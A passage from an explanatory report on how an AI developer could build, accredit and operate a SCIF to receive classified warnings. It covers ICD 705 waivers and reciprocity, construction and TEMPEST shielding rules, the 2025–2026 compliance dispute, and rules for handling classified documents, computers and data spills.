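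An agency also needs a waiver to require more than the standard, even if it has assessed the risk and thinks extra protection is justified. ICD 705 reserves these waivers for exceptional circumstances with a documented mission need. The restriction makes sense because ODNI wanted agencies to accept each other's rooms, and an agency that insisted on thicker walls than the others would have a reason to reject theirs.

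A SCIF with either kind of waiver loses its automatic acceptance by other agencies, because ICS 705-2 obliges them to accept a SCIF only "when there are no waivers". A second agency can still agree to use the room, and the accrediting official has to include a recommendation on this in the waiver request. But the first agency accepted the risk for its own mission, and the second may not want to expose its own information to that risk. In exceptional circumstances, an agency head can also exempt a SCIF from use by other agencies.

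A waiver that saves an AI developer money during construction could later discourage other agencies from using the room. Suppose NSA accredits the room with a waiver for a weak ceiling, and the CIA then receives a warning about a different attack. The CIA could refuse to bring its material there, and the developer's engineers would have to travel to read it.

### Sharing a SCIF, in the rules and in practice

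An agency that wants to use another agency's SCIF regularly needs a co-use agreement, which sets out what each side is responsible for. The agencies' senior security officials, called cognizant security authorities, sign it and can let the tenant agency move in before the formalities are complete. The original agency keeps control of the room's security unless everyone agrees otherwise, and the tenant must accept the existing accreditation if there are no waivers. If the tenant needs the room for something new, such as discussion in a room approved only for reading, it normally pays for the alterations.

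Two exceptions could help a developer briefed by several agencies. A SCIF can hold another organisation's SCI for up to seven days without an agreement, although some programmes have special storage requirements. The SCIF security officer can also lend a conference room for an occasional SCI discussion and tell the security authority within ten days. An agency with a single urgent warning could therefore brief the engineers in a SCIF that another agency had accredited, and leave the documents there for up to a week.

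When agencies share a SCIF and some of the people in it lack access to a particular compartment, the agencies must keep that compartment's material out of those people's sight, perhaps with partitions or privacy screens. The Technical Specifications also allow compartmented areas, which are separate spaces within the SCIF for reading, discussing or storing such material. But they ban separate alarm systems and spin-dial combination locks for these areas, and an agency that adds further measures, such as its own reading room, must report this to ODNI every year. These limits discourage an agency from agreeing to share a SCIF and then building its own inside it.

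In principle, then, a company with a compliant room should need to satisfy only one agency, but companies report problems in practice. At the March 2026 meeting, Stolkey complained of "inconsistency in reciprocity" and a "lack of uniform interpretation across all of our customers". Andrews had raised the same concern in May 2025 and asked for a way to arbitrate disputes between agencies over whether a room was acceptable.

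This testimony is credible but limited. Neither speaker named a room that an agency had refused or said how often it happens, and both represented companies that would save money if agencies were more flexible. Stolkey spoke mainly about TEMPEST requirements. Andrews said the intelligence agencies were giving "very clear guidance" and attributed most of the trouble to the military services' rules for special access programme facilities. If she is right, a developer that receives SCI from intelligence agencies may have an easier time than a defence contractor with customers in several military services.

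Disagreements are still likely, because the rules leave much to individual judgement. Accrediting officials may disagree about whether guards and a controlled lobby make up for a weakness in the walls, and two TEMPEST authorities may assess the same room differently. Adamo Security's *How the ICD 705 policy is helping unify SCIF/SAPF construction standards* argues that successive editions of the Technical Specifications have removed some of this discretion, for instance by requiring government-approved locks on doors, but notes that builders can still choose among three suggested wall types or use their own design. None of these choices requires a waiver, so a second agency could object to a room that the rules oblige it to accept.

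The company has little leverage in such a dispute. ICD 705 binds the agencies and gives the company no right of appeal, and Andrews's request for a way to arbitrate suggests that no good one existed. The rules may also change again, since ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that industry was expecting a new ICS 705-1. A developer would benefit from asking its sponsor during the concept stage which other agencies are likely to send it information, and from having their officials review the design before construction.

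### Keeping accreditation

The room stays accredited only while it remains in the condition the letter describes. The SCIF security officer inspects it every year and sends the results to the accrediting official, who must be told immediately of any change that affects security. The government also reviews the room at least every five years, and more often if the threat, the programmes or the room's record warrant it.

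ICS 705-2 lists changes that require a new accreditation under the standards in force at the time: major modifications to the SCIF, changes in the sensitivity of the programmes it serves, and changes in the threat. A change in the threat could affect an AI developer more than most companies. If a foreign service stepped up its efforts against the developer, the agency might decide that the SCIF needed a new accreditation just when the engineers most needed to use it.

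When ICD 705 took effect, agencies could keep using each existing SCIF under the rules that applied at its last accreditation until its next one. The government later required contractors to plan how to bring SCIFs into compliance. According to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center rescinded that planning requirement on 4 May 2026, but companies still have to meet the security standards as they change.

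An accrediting official who finds security unsatisfactory can suspend or revoke the accreditation. The SCIF then closes until the company fixes the problem, and all the SCI has to go to another SCIF. A large contractor may have another one nearby, but a developer with a single SCIF would have to find a host elsewhere, and after seven days the host would need a formal co-use agreement.

### Closing a SCIF and reopening it

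When the need for a SCIF ends, the accrediting official de-accredits it by formally notifying ODNI through the national register of SCIFs. Staff must first remove all the SCI and any visible trace of the work. Under the Marine Corps procedure for temporary SCIFs, for example, couriers take the classified material and computers to another accredited SCIF, and the unit submits a closing inspection checklist to show that it has left nothing behind.

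The 2022 expiry dates make closure more likely. Adamo Security thinks ODNI introduced them to reduce the number of SCIFs that stay accredited without being needed. An AI developer might want a SCIF like that, empty most of the year but ready when an agency has a warning. The accreditation could lapse unless the developer's agreement with the agency covers the time between warnings.

Reopening a closed SCIF can be much easier than starting again. If the company has kept the room under the controls for Secret information and less than a year has passed since it closed, the accrediting official may re-accredit it once under its original standards, after an inspection and a review of updated paperwork. Adamo Security's *The ICD 705 de-accreditation process and how the facility can be re-accredited* estimates that this takes two months on average and sometimes only days. After a year, officials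 decide case by case, and the firm says the process becomes much harder.

The company's own clearance is also at risk after 12 idle months, so a developer that heard nothing from the government for a year could lose its clearance and the easy way to regain a SCIF at about the same time.

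## How a SCIF is built, and the dispute over shielding

Most of what separates a SCIF from an ordinary office is inside the walls, where it is expensive to correct later. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICS 705-1, sets the basic requirements. It treats the walls, floor, ceiling, doors and windows as part of the perimeter. The perimeter must delay forced entry and show evidence of covert entry. If people will discuss SCI in the room, the perimeter must also keep passers-by from overhearing them.

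The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's Technical Specifications set measurable requirements for these aims. Version 1.5 appeared in March 2020, and its update, 1.5.1, was the baseline in mid-2026.

### Storage, walls and guards

How strong the room must be depends mostly on what staff leave in it overnight. The table gives the version 1.5 figures for SCIFs inside the United States. "Layered security" means what the rules call "security in depth".

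| Kind of room | SCI left there overnight | Walls | Guards must answer an alarm within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary secure working area (under 40 hours' use a month, for up to a year) | None | No special construction, but soundproofing if people discuss SCI | The accrediting official decides whether the room needs an alarm |
| Secure working area | None | Standard acoustic wall | 15 minutes |
| Closed storage | In approved safes | Standard acoustic wall | 15 minutes |
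| Open storage with layered security | On desks and shelves | Standard acoustic wall | 15 minutes |
| Open storage without layered security | On desks and shelves | Acoustic wall reinforced with steel mesh or plywood | 5 minutes |

A closed storage room where nobody discusses SCI is even easier to build, because its walls don't have to meet any standard for blocking sound or forced entry.

The two figures for open storage make sense together. In their chapter on SCIFs overseas, the Technical Specifications rate a reinforced wall at five minutes of resistance to forced entry, so guards who arrive within five minutes should get there before a burglar breaks through. A standard wall would presumably give way sooner, but layered security makes up for this by raising the chance that somebody notices the burglar before he reaches the wall.

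To qualify as having layered security, a site needs at least one layer that the accrediting official accepts. This could be a compound with its own response force, a fence with controlled gates, a building with controlled entrances, lifts and stairwells, or an alarmed office area around the SCIF. A large AI developer probably has something like this already. But the company must manage the building or office controls itself or have a formal agreement covering them, so a developer that rents part of a tower would need its landlord to sign one for the lobby and lifts. Without layered security, the developer would need guards who could reach the room within five minutes at any hour. If it couldn't arrange that, it could lock everything in safes, and the guards would then have 15 minutes to respond.

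The temporary secure working area seems to suit a developer that expects only an occasional briefing. The room needs no special walls, and the company doesn't have to store anything. But the company must lock the room between briefings and admit only people with at least a Secret clearance, so a boardroom that the whole company uses would not qualify. The accrediting official may also want the room searched for listening devices first. Approval lasts a year at most, and a company that asks for longer must have a plan to turn the room into a permanent facility.

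### Keeping sound in and people out

The standard wall has three layers of plasterboard, each five-eighths of an inch thick, on metal or wooden studs with sound-absorbing material between the studs. Two layers go on the inside, with staggered joints so that no gap runs straight through. To build the reinforced version, builders attach steel mesh to the studs with welds or screws every six inches, or glue and screw half-inch plywood to the studs. Existing brick or concrete can be used instead if it is as strong.

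The wall must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, past any raised floor or ceiling tiles. Builders have to finish and paint all of it, including the parts that are normally hidden. ICS 705-1 requires construction that shows evidence of a break-in, and a patched hole is easier to spot on a painted surface. Floors and ceilings must be as strong and as soundproof as the walls, which matters in a building with other tenants above and below.

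Acousticians rate a wall by its sound transmission class, and a higher number means less sound gets through. A room for ordinary discussion needs a rating of at least 45. At that level, someone outside might faintly hear loud speech but couldn't understand it. A room with amplified sound, such as a video conference, needs at least 50. In the instrumented test, a technician places a loudspeaker six feet from the wall and checks many points along the perimeter, including the doors and air vents. If the room fails, the company can add dense material, keep people away from the outside of the wall, or fit small speakers to doors, windows and ducts to mask the conversation with noise.

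These ratings apply only to eavesdroppers who listen without equipment. The Technical Specifications state that the acoustic rules are not meant to stop deliberate interception with equipment, such as a microphone fixed to the far side of the wall. A developer therefore can't rely on a good acoustic test if it doesn't know who rents the next office.

A SCIF has one main door. It needs a government-approved combination lock and deadbolt, a closer that won't hold it open, and hinges that a burglar can't take apart from outside. Staff can use a badge reader to enter during the day, but it must not be used to secure the room when it is empty. Fire codes may require more doors, and an exit-only door must have an alarm that is always on. Designers should avoid windows, especially on the ground floor. Any windows must not open and must block sound and the view in. Those less than 18 feet above the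 ground, or above anything a burglar could stand on, also need an alarm and protection against forced entry.

Air ducts can carry sound out of a SCIF, so builders line them to absorb it. A person could also get in through a duct, so an opening of more than 96 square inches, slightly larger than a sheet of US letter paper, needs steel bars or a grille unless it is less than six inches wide in one direction. An access hatch, normally inside the SCIF, lets security staff check that nobody has cut the bars. Pipes and cables that serve the rest of the building should not pass through the room without the accrediting official's approval. A developer that converts a finished office into a SCIF could easily find its own network cables running across the ceiling.

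### Alarms, entry and telephones

The alarm must be on whenever the SCIF is empty. It uses door switches and motion sensors connected to a control unit inside the room. The system sends encrypted signals to the monitoring station and has 24 hours of backup power. To test the motion sensors, someone walks four steps at one step a second, in different parts of the room and from different directions. The alarm must go off in at least three of every four trials. The company repeats the test every six months. If the system gives more than one false alarm in 30 days, the company must find and fix the cause.

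Guards who answer an alarm secure the site, but someone indoctrinated for SCI must then come to search the room and reset the system, normally within 60 minutes. If the alarm breaks down, indoctrinated staff must occupy the SCIF until it works again, or guards must watch the outside continuously. The 60-minute response time would be a burden for a developer with only three or four indoctrinated engineers, because one of them would have to stay within an hour of the office every night.

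The company can run the alarm over its own network only if the computer hosting the alarm software is in a locked room where people without SCI clearance must be escorted, and firewalls or similar measures isolate that computer's traffic. If anyone can reprogram part of the alarm remotely, the company must monitor the network continuously. A developer whose uncleared staff run all its cameras and door alarms from one system would have to prevent those staff from controlling the SCIF's alarm.

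During the day, the best access control is an indoctrinated person at the entrance who recognises everyone. Otherwise, an automatic system must check two of three things: a badge, a personal code, and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The manufacturer must certify in writing that the system would admit an unauthorised person no more than once in 10,000 attempts and reject an authorised one no more than once in 1,000. A small SCIF with one entrance may be able to use a simple keypad instead.

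An unclassified desk telephone is a risk because its microphone is wired to the outside world. The rules require telephones that don't transmit sound when not in use, and the accrediting official presumes that an unapproved model transmits sound when idle until a test shows otherwise. A company can buy approved telephones or run the lines through a special switch in a space with protection equivalent to the SCIF's.

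### Builders and materials

Under ICS 705-1, US companies must design and build SCIFs using "US persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents and some refugees as well as citizens. The Technical Specifications give preference to citizens, and the accrediting official must put extra safeguards in the construction security plan if non-citizens work on the project. Only US citizens may install and test the alarm.

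The rule for builders may become stricter. At the advisory committee's March 2026 meeting, according to the National Archives transcript, an audience member asked whether ODNI still wanted to limit construction to citizens. LaToya Coleman, an industry member, recalled that an ODNI official had said the year before that this was under consideration. ODNI's representative, Lisa Perez, did not know of the idea and promised to find out. Such a change would leave developers with fewer builders to choose from.

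The elaborate rules for buying, shipping and guarding building materials apply mainly to SCIFs abroad. But even in the United States, nobody may put drawings that identify a room as a SCIF on an unprotected computer system or the internet without encryption. Workers who have to enter a SCIF already in use need clearances or escorts, although a barrier between them and the working area can remove the need for escorts.

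### How signals escape

Soundproof walls do not stop radio waves. STIG Viewer's *ECTC 1*, a copy of a military security control, explains that all electronic equipment can give off weak signals related to the data it handles, and that anyone who intercepts and analyses them may learn the data. For instance, a cable between a computer and its screen can act as a small aerial. TEMPEST is the code word for the study and control of these signals.

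In *An Adamo security expert explains what the DIA RF memo says*, Chance says that TEMPEST was a major worry in the 1980s, when computers used a lot of power and leaked a lot of energy, and that later equipment was more efficient and leaked less, but the receivers available to spies became more sensitive. Chance is president of Adamo Security, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

There are three ways to stop eavesdroppers from picking up the signals that computers give off. One is to keep eavesdroppers at a distance. Another is to use specially built computers or put ordinary ones in shielded cabinets. The third is to shield the whole room with a continuous layer of metal, often foil behind the plasterboard. Doors and windows may need treatment too, and metal pipes may need grounding or a non-conducting section so that they don't carry the signals out.

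Engineers measure shielding in decibels. Every 10 decibels cuts the power of an escaping signal to a tenth, so 40 decibels cuts it to one ten-thousandth. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so 40 decibels of shielding would force an eavesdropper who could have picked up the signal from 100 metres away to come within one metre.

According to SAME, the certified TEMPEST technical authority makes the final decision on what a site needs. Under the Technical Specifications, the authority should direct a company to install shielding if the SCIF processes information electronically and the signals would still be too strong at the edge of the "inspectable space". This space is roughly the area around the equipment where an eavesdropper couldn't practically operate, or where the company or government could find and remove one.

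A developer with its own fenced campus might therefore need no shielding, while one that shares a wall with strangers probably would. A SCIF that engineers use only for conversation and paper documents should be less likely to need it than one with classified computers. The authority also consults a classified NSA list of technical threats, and the Technical Specifications say that a site may need extra measures if countries that pose a high technical threat have diplomats in the area. San Francisco, where several AI developers have offices, has a Chinese consulate.

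Officials have struggled for decades to make these judgements consistently. *Better Evaluations Needed To Determine Required Countermeasures*, a federal audit, found that the military services sometimes bought TEMPEST protection without checking whether they needed it, and that both they and contractors sometimes processed classified information without any evaluation. The Defense Investigative Service, DCSA's predecessor, carried out many of the evaluations at the time and believed that its staff lacked adequate training.

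Chance gives a similar, more recent account. He has worked on hundreds of SCIF projects but has communicated directly with only one TEMPEST authority. He considers the authorities' guidance inconsistent from project to project, and attributes this partly to differences in how well they understand construction and radio.

### From the Navy's rule to the 2025 deadline

Agencies could avoid these individual judgements by shielding every SCIF. According to Chance, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried this in November 2022 with a memorandum requiring approved shielding on the floors, ceilings, walls, windows and doors of all SCIFs, including those already in use. Four days later it withdrew the memorandum, but advised anyone planning a new SCIF to allow for shielding or face the cost later.

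In July 2023, the Navy adopted a narrower rule that required approved shielding in all its future SCIFs, and in existing ones when they were renovated. The rule also covered SCIFs that support Navy missions, so a contractor working for the Navy had to install shielding that another customer might not have asked for.

Industry wanted a single policy for implementing ICD 705 and TEMPEST. According to the National Archives' *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Report* (2024), Kathy Andrews of Northrop Grumman told the November 2024 meeting that the government had no common policy. At the same meeting, the Department of Homeland Security reported that all 204 of its SCIFs already complied with ICD 705.

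*Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) describes a January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence requiring every SCIF and special access programme facility in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. The requirement would end the exemption for SCIFs accredited under older rules. Contractors also had to write compliance plans. Fisher, who manages facilities security at Honeywell Aerospace, recalls that most companies spent much of 2025 working out which of their secure rooms were worth the investment.

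Fisher reports that the government's reason was a large increase in the threat since 2010, as China and Russia had become much better at intercepting electronic communications and getting around security systems. The supporting evidence is presumably secret, but there are good reasons to take the claim seriously anyway. A receiver in a neighbouring office can intercept signals without breaking a lock or leaving an entry in a server log, so a company that lost secrets this way would probably never know, and could not report it. The harm would fall mainly on the government's intelligence sources, so the company has less reason than the government to pay for prevention.

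The government has also underestimated this kind of spying before. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that TEMPEST protection is worth its high cost. It quotes David Boak, a communications security expert who warned in about 1973 against relaxing technical standards to save time and money. About a decade later, an NSA operation called Project GUNMAN found Soviet bugs in typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. These were planted devices rather than accidental leaks, but they sent what they recorded by radio, and a shielded room would have made those signals much harder to receive.

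More recently, Chance says, an accrediting official visiting one of his firm's projects praised the workmanship and the TEMPEST measures, then told him that all of it was "known to be compromised already". She would not explain. If she was right, the threat is real, but shielding built to the existing designs might not stop it.

### Whether ODNI rewrote the directive

Several firms told their clients that the rules had changed in 2025. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) called the change the largest overhaul of SCIF standards in 15 years. They wrote that the new version of ICD 705 required shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, and that many, if not most, existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild. A builder's guide, DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), gave the requirement as at least 40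 decibels of shielding at frequencies from 10 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the overhaul was not completed in 2025. At the March meeting, industry was still waiting for a new ICS 705-1. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) reports that version 1.5.1 of the Technical Specifications remained in force and that a revision was still to come. The lawyers' alert also dates the original directive to 2008, but ODNI issued it in May 2010. The section on shielding walls in version 1.5 does not contain the 40-decibel figure and leaves the decision to the TEMPEST authority. The builder may have taken the figure from guidance with restricted circulation or from one agency's requirements.

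ODNI therefore probably did not rewrite the directive in 2025, but set a deadline for older rooms to meet the existing one. The deadline could easily be mistaken for a new rule, because companies with SCIFs from before 2010 would have to meet the existing rules for the first time, and the Navy was already demanding shielding from its contractors. This matters to an AI developer because, under the existing rules, it may not need shielding if the TEMPEST authority finds that its site is safe without it.

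The sources also give different deadlines. Fisher gives the end of 2028, while Stolley and colleagues wrote that contractors had to finish their plans by the end of 2025 and carry them out over the following four or five years, depending on the agency.

### Industry's objections and the withdrawal of the plans

In December 2025, Congress passed an intelligence and defence law with a section headed "Estimate of cost to ensure compliance with Intelligence Community Directive 705". The heading suggests that, almost a year after the memorandum, lawmakers still lacked a cost estimate and wanted one.

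Industry's fullest public objections came at the March 2026 meeting, where Christopher Stolkey spoke in Andrews's place. The government was developing a tool to assess the TEMPEST risk at each site. Stolkey welcomed this in principle but said the tool seemed to be heading towards rating everything as high risk, in which case "nothing is high risk". He also objected to tearing out walls and rebuilding them, because few companies have spare secure space where a programme can continue during the work. He asked the government to look for other solutions.

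His broadest objection was that companies face more pressing threats. He suspected that senior security managers given an extra million dollars would spend it on insider threats, cyberattacks and the supply chain before TEMPEST. He is probably right about his colleagues, but their priorities are weak evidence about the danger, because companies can often detect a hacked server or a dishonest employee but can hardly ever detect an eavesdropper's aerial.

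The complaint about the risk tool is stronger. If every site gets the same high rating, the tool can't help anyone decide which walls to rebuild first, even if the threat is as serious as the government believes. AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and intelligence, similarly argues that officials have moved from managing the risk of each SCIF to enforcing compliance, and that this makes SCIFs more expensive and complicated.

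Officials were also divided. ODNI sets the standard, but Jeffrey Spinnanger of the Department of War told the meeting that his department was "by far" the main one paying for these facilities. He wanted his department's leaders to understand both the risk to the missions that need SCIFs and the practical consequences of the rules. Industry and ODNI were due to meet that Friday, and Stolkey expected the dates in the compliance plans to change.

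On 4 May 2026, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for plans. Cushman & Wakefield takes this to mean that there is no longer a common timetable, and that each programme and sponsoring agency now decides how soon a SCIF must comply. The firm also reports that the center had explicitly said currently accredited rooms would not be exempt from the revised standard, and that most contractors with active classified work were continuing to build and upgrade. Cushman & Wakefield has an interest in the matter, since it advises companies on property and warns them against delay, but its account of the rules is consistent with Stolkey's prediction.

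Some contractors may still be working towards the old 2028 deadline. Fisher's July 2026 article gives that date without mentioning the withdrawal. The January 2025 memorandum may survive in some form without the plans, so a company with an older SCIF would need its accrediting official to confirm what applies.

An AI developer would normally be building a new room, so it would avoid the worst of this dispute. But it could still finish an unshielded SCIF shortly before a revised standard requires shielding. ODNI has advised since 2010 that shielding should be installed during the original construction, because adding it later costs significantly more. However, a developer can't safely add as much as it likes, because exceeding the standard requires a waiver. It would do better to ask the TEMPEST authority during design to recommend shielding for the site. The recommended shielding would then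 count as part of meeting the standard. The developer should also ask its sponsor which version of the Technical Specifications the accrediting official will use at the final inspection.

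## How classified material is handled at a company site

Once a SCIF is open, its security depends mostly on how staff handle the material inside. 32 CFR Part 117 sets the minimum rules for all classified material that companies hold. According to the eCFR, companies handling SCI must also follow the intelligence agencies' directives and standards, which the sponsoring agency applies through the contract.

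The detailed instructions depend on which agency accredited the room. The Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012) applies to contractors in SCIFs that the Defense Intelligence Agency accredited. Its three volumes cover documents and computers; buildings, visitors and technical security; and personnel and industrial security. If NSA accredited a developer's SCIF, the developer would presumably get its instructions from NSA.

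### From delivery to destruction

Suppose an intelligence agency sends an AI developer a Top Secret report, in an SCI compartment, about a foreign intelligence service's attempts to access the developer's model weights. The table lists the main steps in handling the report at the company and the sections of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations that govern them. The agency's SCI instructions can add requirements at any step.

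| Step | Governing section | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery and receipt | 117.15(f), 2001.46 | The sender, then an authorised recipient |
| Logging | 117.15(e) | The company's Top Secret control official |
| Storage | 117.15(c) | The company, and whoever has the report at the time |
| Reading and discussion | 117.15(a) and (h) | The company, and the person who discloses the information |
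| Copying | 2001.45(b) | An authorised person who knows the copying procedures |
| Notes | 117.15(e) | The company, and in practice the author |
| New documents based on the report | 117.13 | The author, whose name or identifier goes on the document |
| Sending the report elsewhere | 117.15(f) | The company, with the contracting agency's written permission |
| Destruction | 117.15(e) and (g) | Two authorised people |

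The eCFR's *Safeguarding* prohibits sending Top Secret material by post or commercial carrier. A courier with a Top Secret clearance could bring a Top Secret report, or the agency could send it over an approved communications system. A Secret report could come by registered mail. A paper copy travels in two sealed layers. The inner layer shows the classification, and the outer layer gives no sign that the contents are classified. The recipient checks for tampering, confirms the contents and acknowledges receipt.

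The Top Secret control official then logs the report, numbers each copy and gets a receipt whenever a copy changes hands. The company must also inventory its Top Secret material every year. According to the eCFR, files on an authorised computer may not need individual numbers if the company has other ways to account for them.

A classified report is stored in the SCIF, either in a safe or in the open, depending on the room's accreditation. The combination to a lock needs the same protection as the most highly classified material behind it, so an engineer can't keep it in an ordinary password manager. It must normally be changed when someone who knows it no longer needs access. In January 2026, contractors regained the authority to approve their own open storage areas for collateral material, but they can't approve their own SCIFs.

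Need-to-know is tied to a classified contract or agreement, so the developer's agreement with its sponsor would probably have to include defending the developer's own network as part of the work.

Authorised staff can copy a classified document if they need to, unless the originating agency has forbidden it, but every copy is subject to the same controls as the original. Notes towards a finished document count as "working papers". The author dates them, marks each page with the highest classification it contains, and destroys them when they are no longer useful. An author who keeps working papers for more than 180 days or sends them off the site must mark them like a finished document.

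An engineer who writes a repair plan that restates part of the report must carry over its markings. This is derivative classification, and she must have had training in it within the past two years. If the plan draws on several reports, it has to list them all and keep the longest period of classification among them. She should put a small classified portion in a separate addendum where possible, according to the eCFR's *Classification*. Uncleared colleagues could then work from the rest of the plan.

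The engineer might also find something herself that she thinks the government would want to classify, such as an attacker's tools on a company server. The company must then protect the material as if it were classified and ask the interested agency for a decision. Even if the government has the necessary ownership or control, the agency can classify the material only if it incorporates classified information the company had already been given. Server logs the engineer finds on her own should therefore normally stay unclassified, but an analysis that uses a clue from the report to pick out the same logs might be classified.

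If a classified report leaks to the press, staff must keep protecting it until the contracting agency tells them otherwise, and the company must notify its overseeing agency if an employee downloads the leaked version. The rule mentions only employees, but an AI developer that collects large amounts of web text to train models could easily download a leaked report without anyone noticing. The company must ask the contracting agency before treating the report as declassified, even if the automatic declassification date printed on it has passed.

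The company also has little freedom to share the report. It can't give classified information received under one agency's contract to another agency without specific authorisation, so a developer warned by NSA couldn't decide by itself to show the report to the FBI. It couldn't warn another AI developer either, unless the disclosure served a contract or another purpose of the contracting agency. The company's outside lawyers can't see the report in a lawsuit unless the agency with jurisdiction over the information agrees.

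Even unclassified information about a classified contract needs review before publication, including in promotional material and shareholder reports. The company can usually disclose the contract's existence, general subject and value. A developer that publishes accounts of attacks on its systems would have to check that those accounts didn't draw on information from the contract.

An employee who carries a report to another site must keep it with him throughout the journey and take an inventory before leaving and on returning. If he has to stay overnight, he arranges in advance to store it at a government site or another cleared company. On a commercial flight, he carries a letter that gives his height and weight and asks airport staff not to open the package, though they may X-ray it.

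When the report is no longer needed, the company follows the disposal instructions in its contract. It can burn, pulp or shred paper, but any equipment it uses must meet NSA's standards. Two authorised people destroy Top Secret material, and the company keeps the record of the destruction for two years.

At the end of a contract, the company returns the government's material but may keep copies for two years unless the agency objects. To keep them longer, it must give a reason and get permission. The company must return or destroy material it did not receive under a specific contract, such as papers from a classified meeting, within a year. A developer that wanted to compare a new intrusion with one from three years earlier might no longer have the earlier report.

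### The daily routine

At the end of each working day, staff check that all classified material is put away and every safe is locked. They record the checks on a government form, the SF 701, according to STIG Viewer's *End-of-Day Checks* (2025), a copy of a military security requirement. With a daily check, the company should find out within hours if someone leaves a document out. Sites that work in shifts do the check after the last shift that used classified material, and sites that operate continuously don't need it.

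The company must also have a way to stop people from bringing in or removing classified material without permission. Unless technical measures such as alarms are enough, it posts notices at the entrances and randomly inspects people's belongings, but only in areas where classified work takes place. Under the rule, companies are to take legal advice on their procedures. This would be sensible for a developer whose employees are used to taking laptops off site.

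An indoctrinated engineer can enter the SCIF because her name is on its access list. Before a visitor sees classified information, the host confirms the visitor's clearance in a government database, or through a letter from the visitor's employer if the database isn't available. The person who will disclose the information must also confirm the visitor's need-to-know. An uncleared visitor, such as an electrician, needs an escort, and staff must put away or cover any classified material before he enters.

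A briefing for several AI developers at once could fall under stricter rules for classified meetings. A government agency must authorise the meeting and approve the location, the security arrangements and the people attending. Staff check photo identification against a list at the door. Speakers present aloud or on a screen and can't hand out copies of classified slides. Any notes on classified points are also classified.

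Phones, smartwatches and other personal devices normally stay outside the SCIF because they contain microphones, cameras and radios. Under a military checklist reproduced in cyber.trackr.live's *DoD Compliance · STIG*, using portable electronic devices where people process classified information is a security failing unless a TEMPEST authority has reviewed the devices and an authorizing official has approved them. A security engineer working in the SCIF therefore can't receive an alert on her phone or use it to approve a login.

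The last person out sets the alarm, and the company records who set it and who turned it off. The rules for responding to an alarm are looser in collateral areas than in SCIFs. In a collateral area, uncleared guards can respond first, and nobody has to go inside if the alarm resets and the guards see no damage. If the alarm doesn't reset and there is damage, the guards stay until a cleared team arrives. The company must report any delay of more than an hour by the end of the next business day.

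### Classified computers

Which agency authorises a classified computer depends on the data it will hold. DCSA authorises computers that will hold collateral information. According to DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, it uses the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government.

The company first assigns responsibilities, then rates how much harm a breach of the computer system would cause. Unless the contract says otherwise, it starts from a moderate rating for confidentiality and low ratings for integrity and availability, which puts keeping the data secret ahead of keeping the computer running. The company selects security controls to match the ratings, installs and tests them, and sends the results to DCSA. If DCSA authorises the system, the company has to keep monitoring it.

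An information system security manager is in charge of this work and must be an employee cleared for the most highly classified data on the system. The manager writes the security plan, trains users and makes sure the company inspects each system at least once a year. Changes that affect security may require a new authorization. This would be unfamiliar to engineers at an AI developer, who may be used to updating software several times a day.

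Under ICD 503, an intelligence agency decides whether a computer system can be used for SCI. The US Intelligence Community (2008) adopted the directive so that agencies could trust one another's computers. The decision is called accreditation in the 2008 text, but officials now usually call it an authorization to operate. A certification agent first tests the system. An authorizing official, who can't be the same person, then decides how much risk to accept and can accredit the system, accredit it with conditions or refuse. This official must be a government employee and is normally the agency's chief information officer.

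ICD 503 requires the official to weigh security against cost and mission needs, because very high security "can be extremely expensive" and may get in the way of essential work. The official can delegate the decision only for systems where a breach would have a low or moderate impact. A system holding intelligence about a foreign service's methods could well be above that limit, in which case a senior official would have to decide on the developer's application personally.

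Agencies must accept one another's technical tests and may test only what is different about the new setting. But a second agency doesn't have to accredit the system for its own use, so a developer briefed by both NSA and the CIA might still need two accreditation decisions.

Classified computers are separate from the company's ordinary network. ICD 503 allows agencies to connect their systems to contractors' accredited systems, sometimes under a formal agreement, and a developer could in principle receive reports this way. The developer would still need a way to get unclassified information from the SCIF to the engineers outside. For instance, if a report contains a list of hostile internet addresses that the agency has marked unclassified, someone must transfer the list to the company's network without transferring anything else.

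Moving a file from a classified computer to an unclassified one is risky because the file may contain data the user can't see, such as hidden text or earlier drafts. Companies give this job to specially trained staff called data transfer agents. DCSA's *DSS Assessment and Authorization Process Manual Version 2.0*, an older guide, has a section on their training. Copying a file onto a classified computer can't leak secrets by itself, but it can bring in malicious software. A developer that wanted to examine an attacker's tools on a classified computer would therefore need an approved way to import them.

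Users of a classified system also have to accept monitoring, and the government can use the results against them in criminal or disciplinary proceedings.

### When classified data reaches the company network

A data spill happens when classified information appears on an unclassified system, often by accident. For example, an engineer who has read a report in the SCIF might return to her desk and type one of its details into the company's chat system. The message could then spread to her colleagues' laptops, a search index and several backups before anyone noticed the mistake.

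The company must already have a plan to assess, report, isolate and contain a spill, and to clean the affected systems. Under the eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, it immediately starts a preliminary inquiry, which includes checking that the information is classified. If the inquiry confirms a loss, compromise or suspected compromise, the company promptly sends an initial report to the agency that oversees it. The final report names the people mainly responsible and gives their social security numbers, any previous violations and any disciplinary action. An Air Force contract clause, DAFFARS's *Security Incident Reporting and Procedures* (2024), also requires contractors to notify the contracting activity.

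Cleaning up a spill of classified data is harder on solid-state drives. They spread data across their memory cells to even out wear, so overwriting a file may leave the old version in cells that the computer can no longer reach. Industry asked the government to help devise a cleaning procedure for these drives, and the request was still open in March 2026, according to the National Archives. Until a procedure is agreed, a company may have to destroy a drive to satisfy the agency. Destroying one laptop's drive costs little, but a developer that stores its messages in a large shared data centre could have trouble even identifying the affected drives.

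### Reporting on employees and intruders

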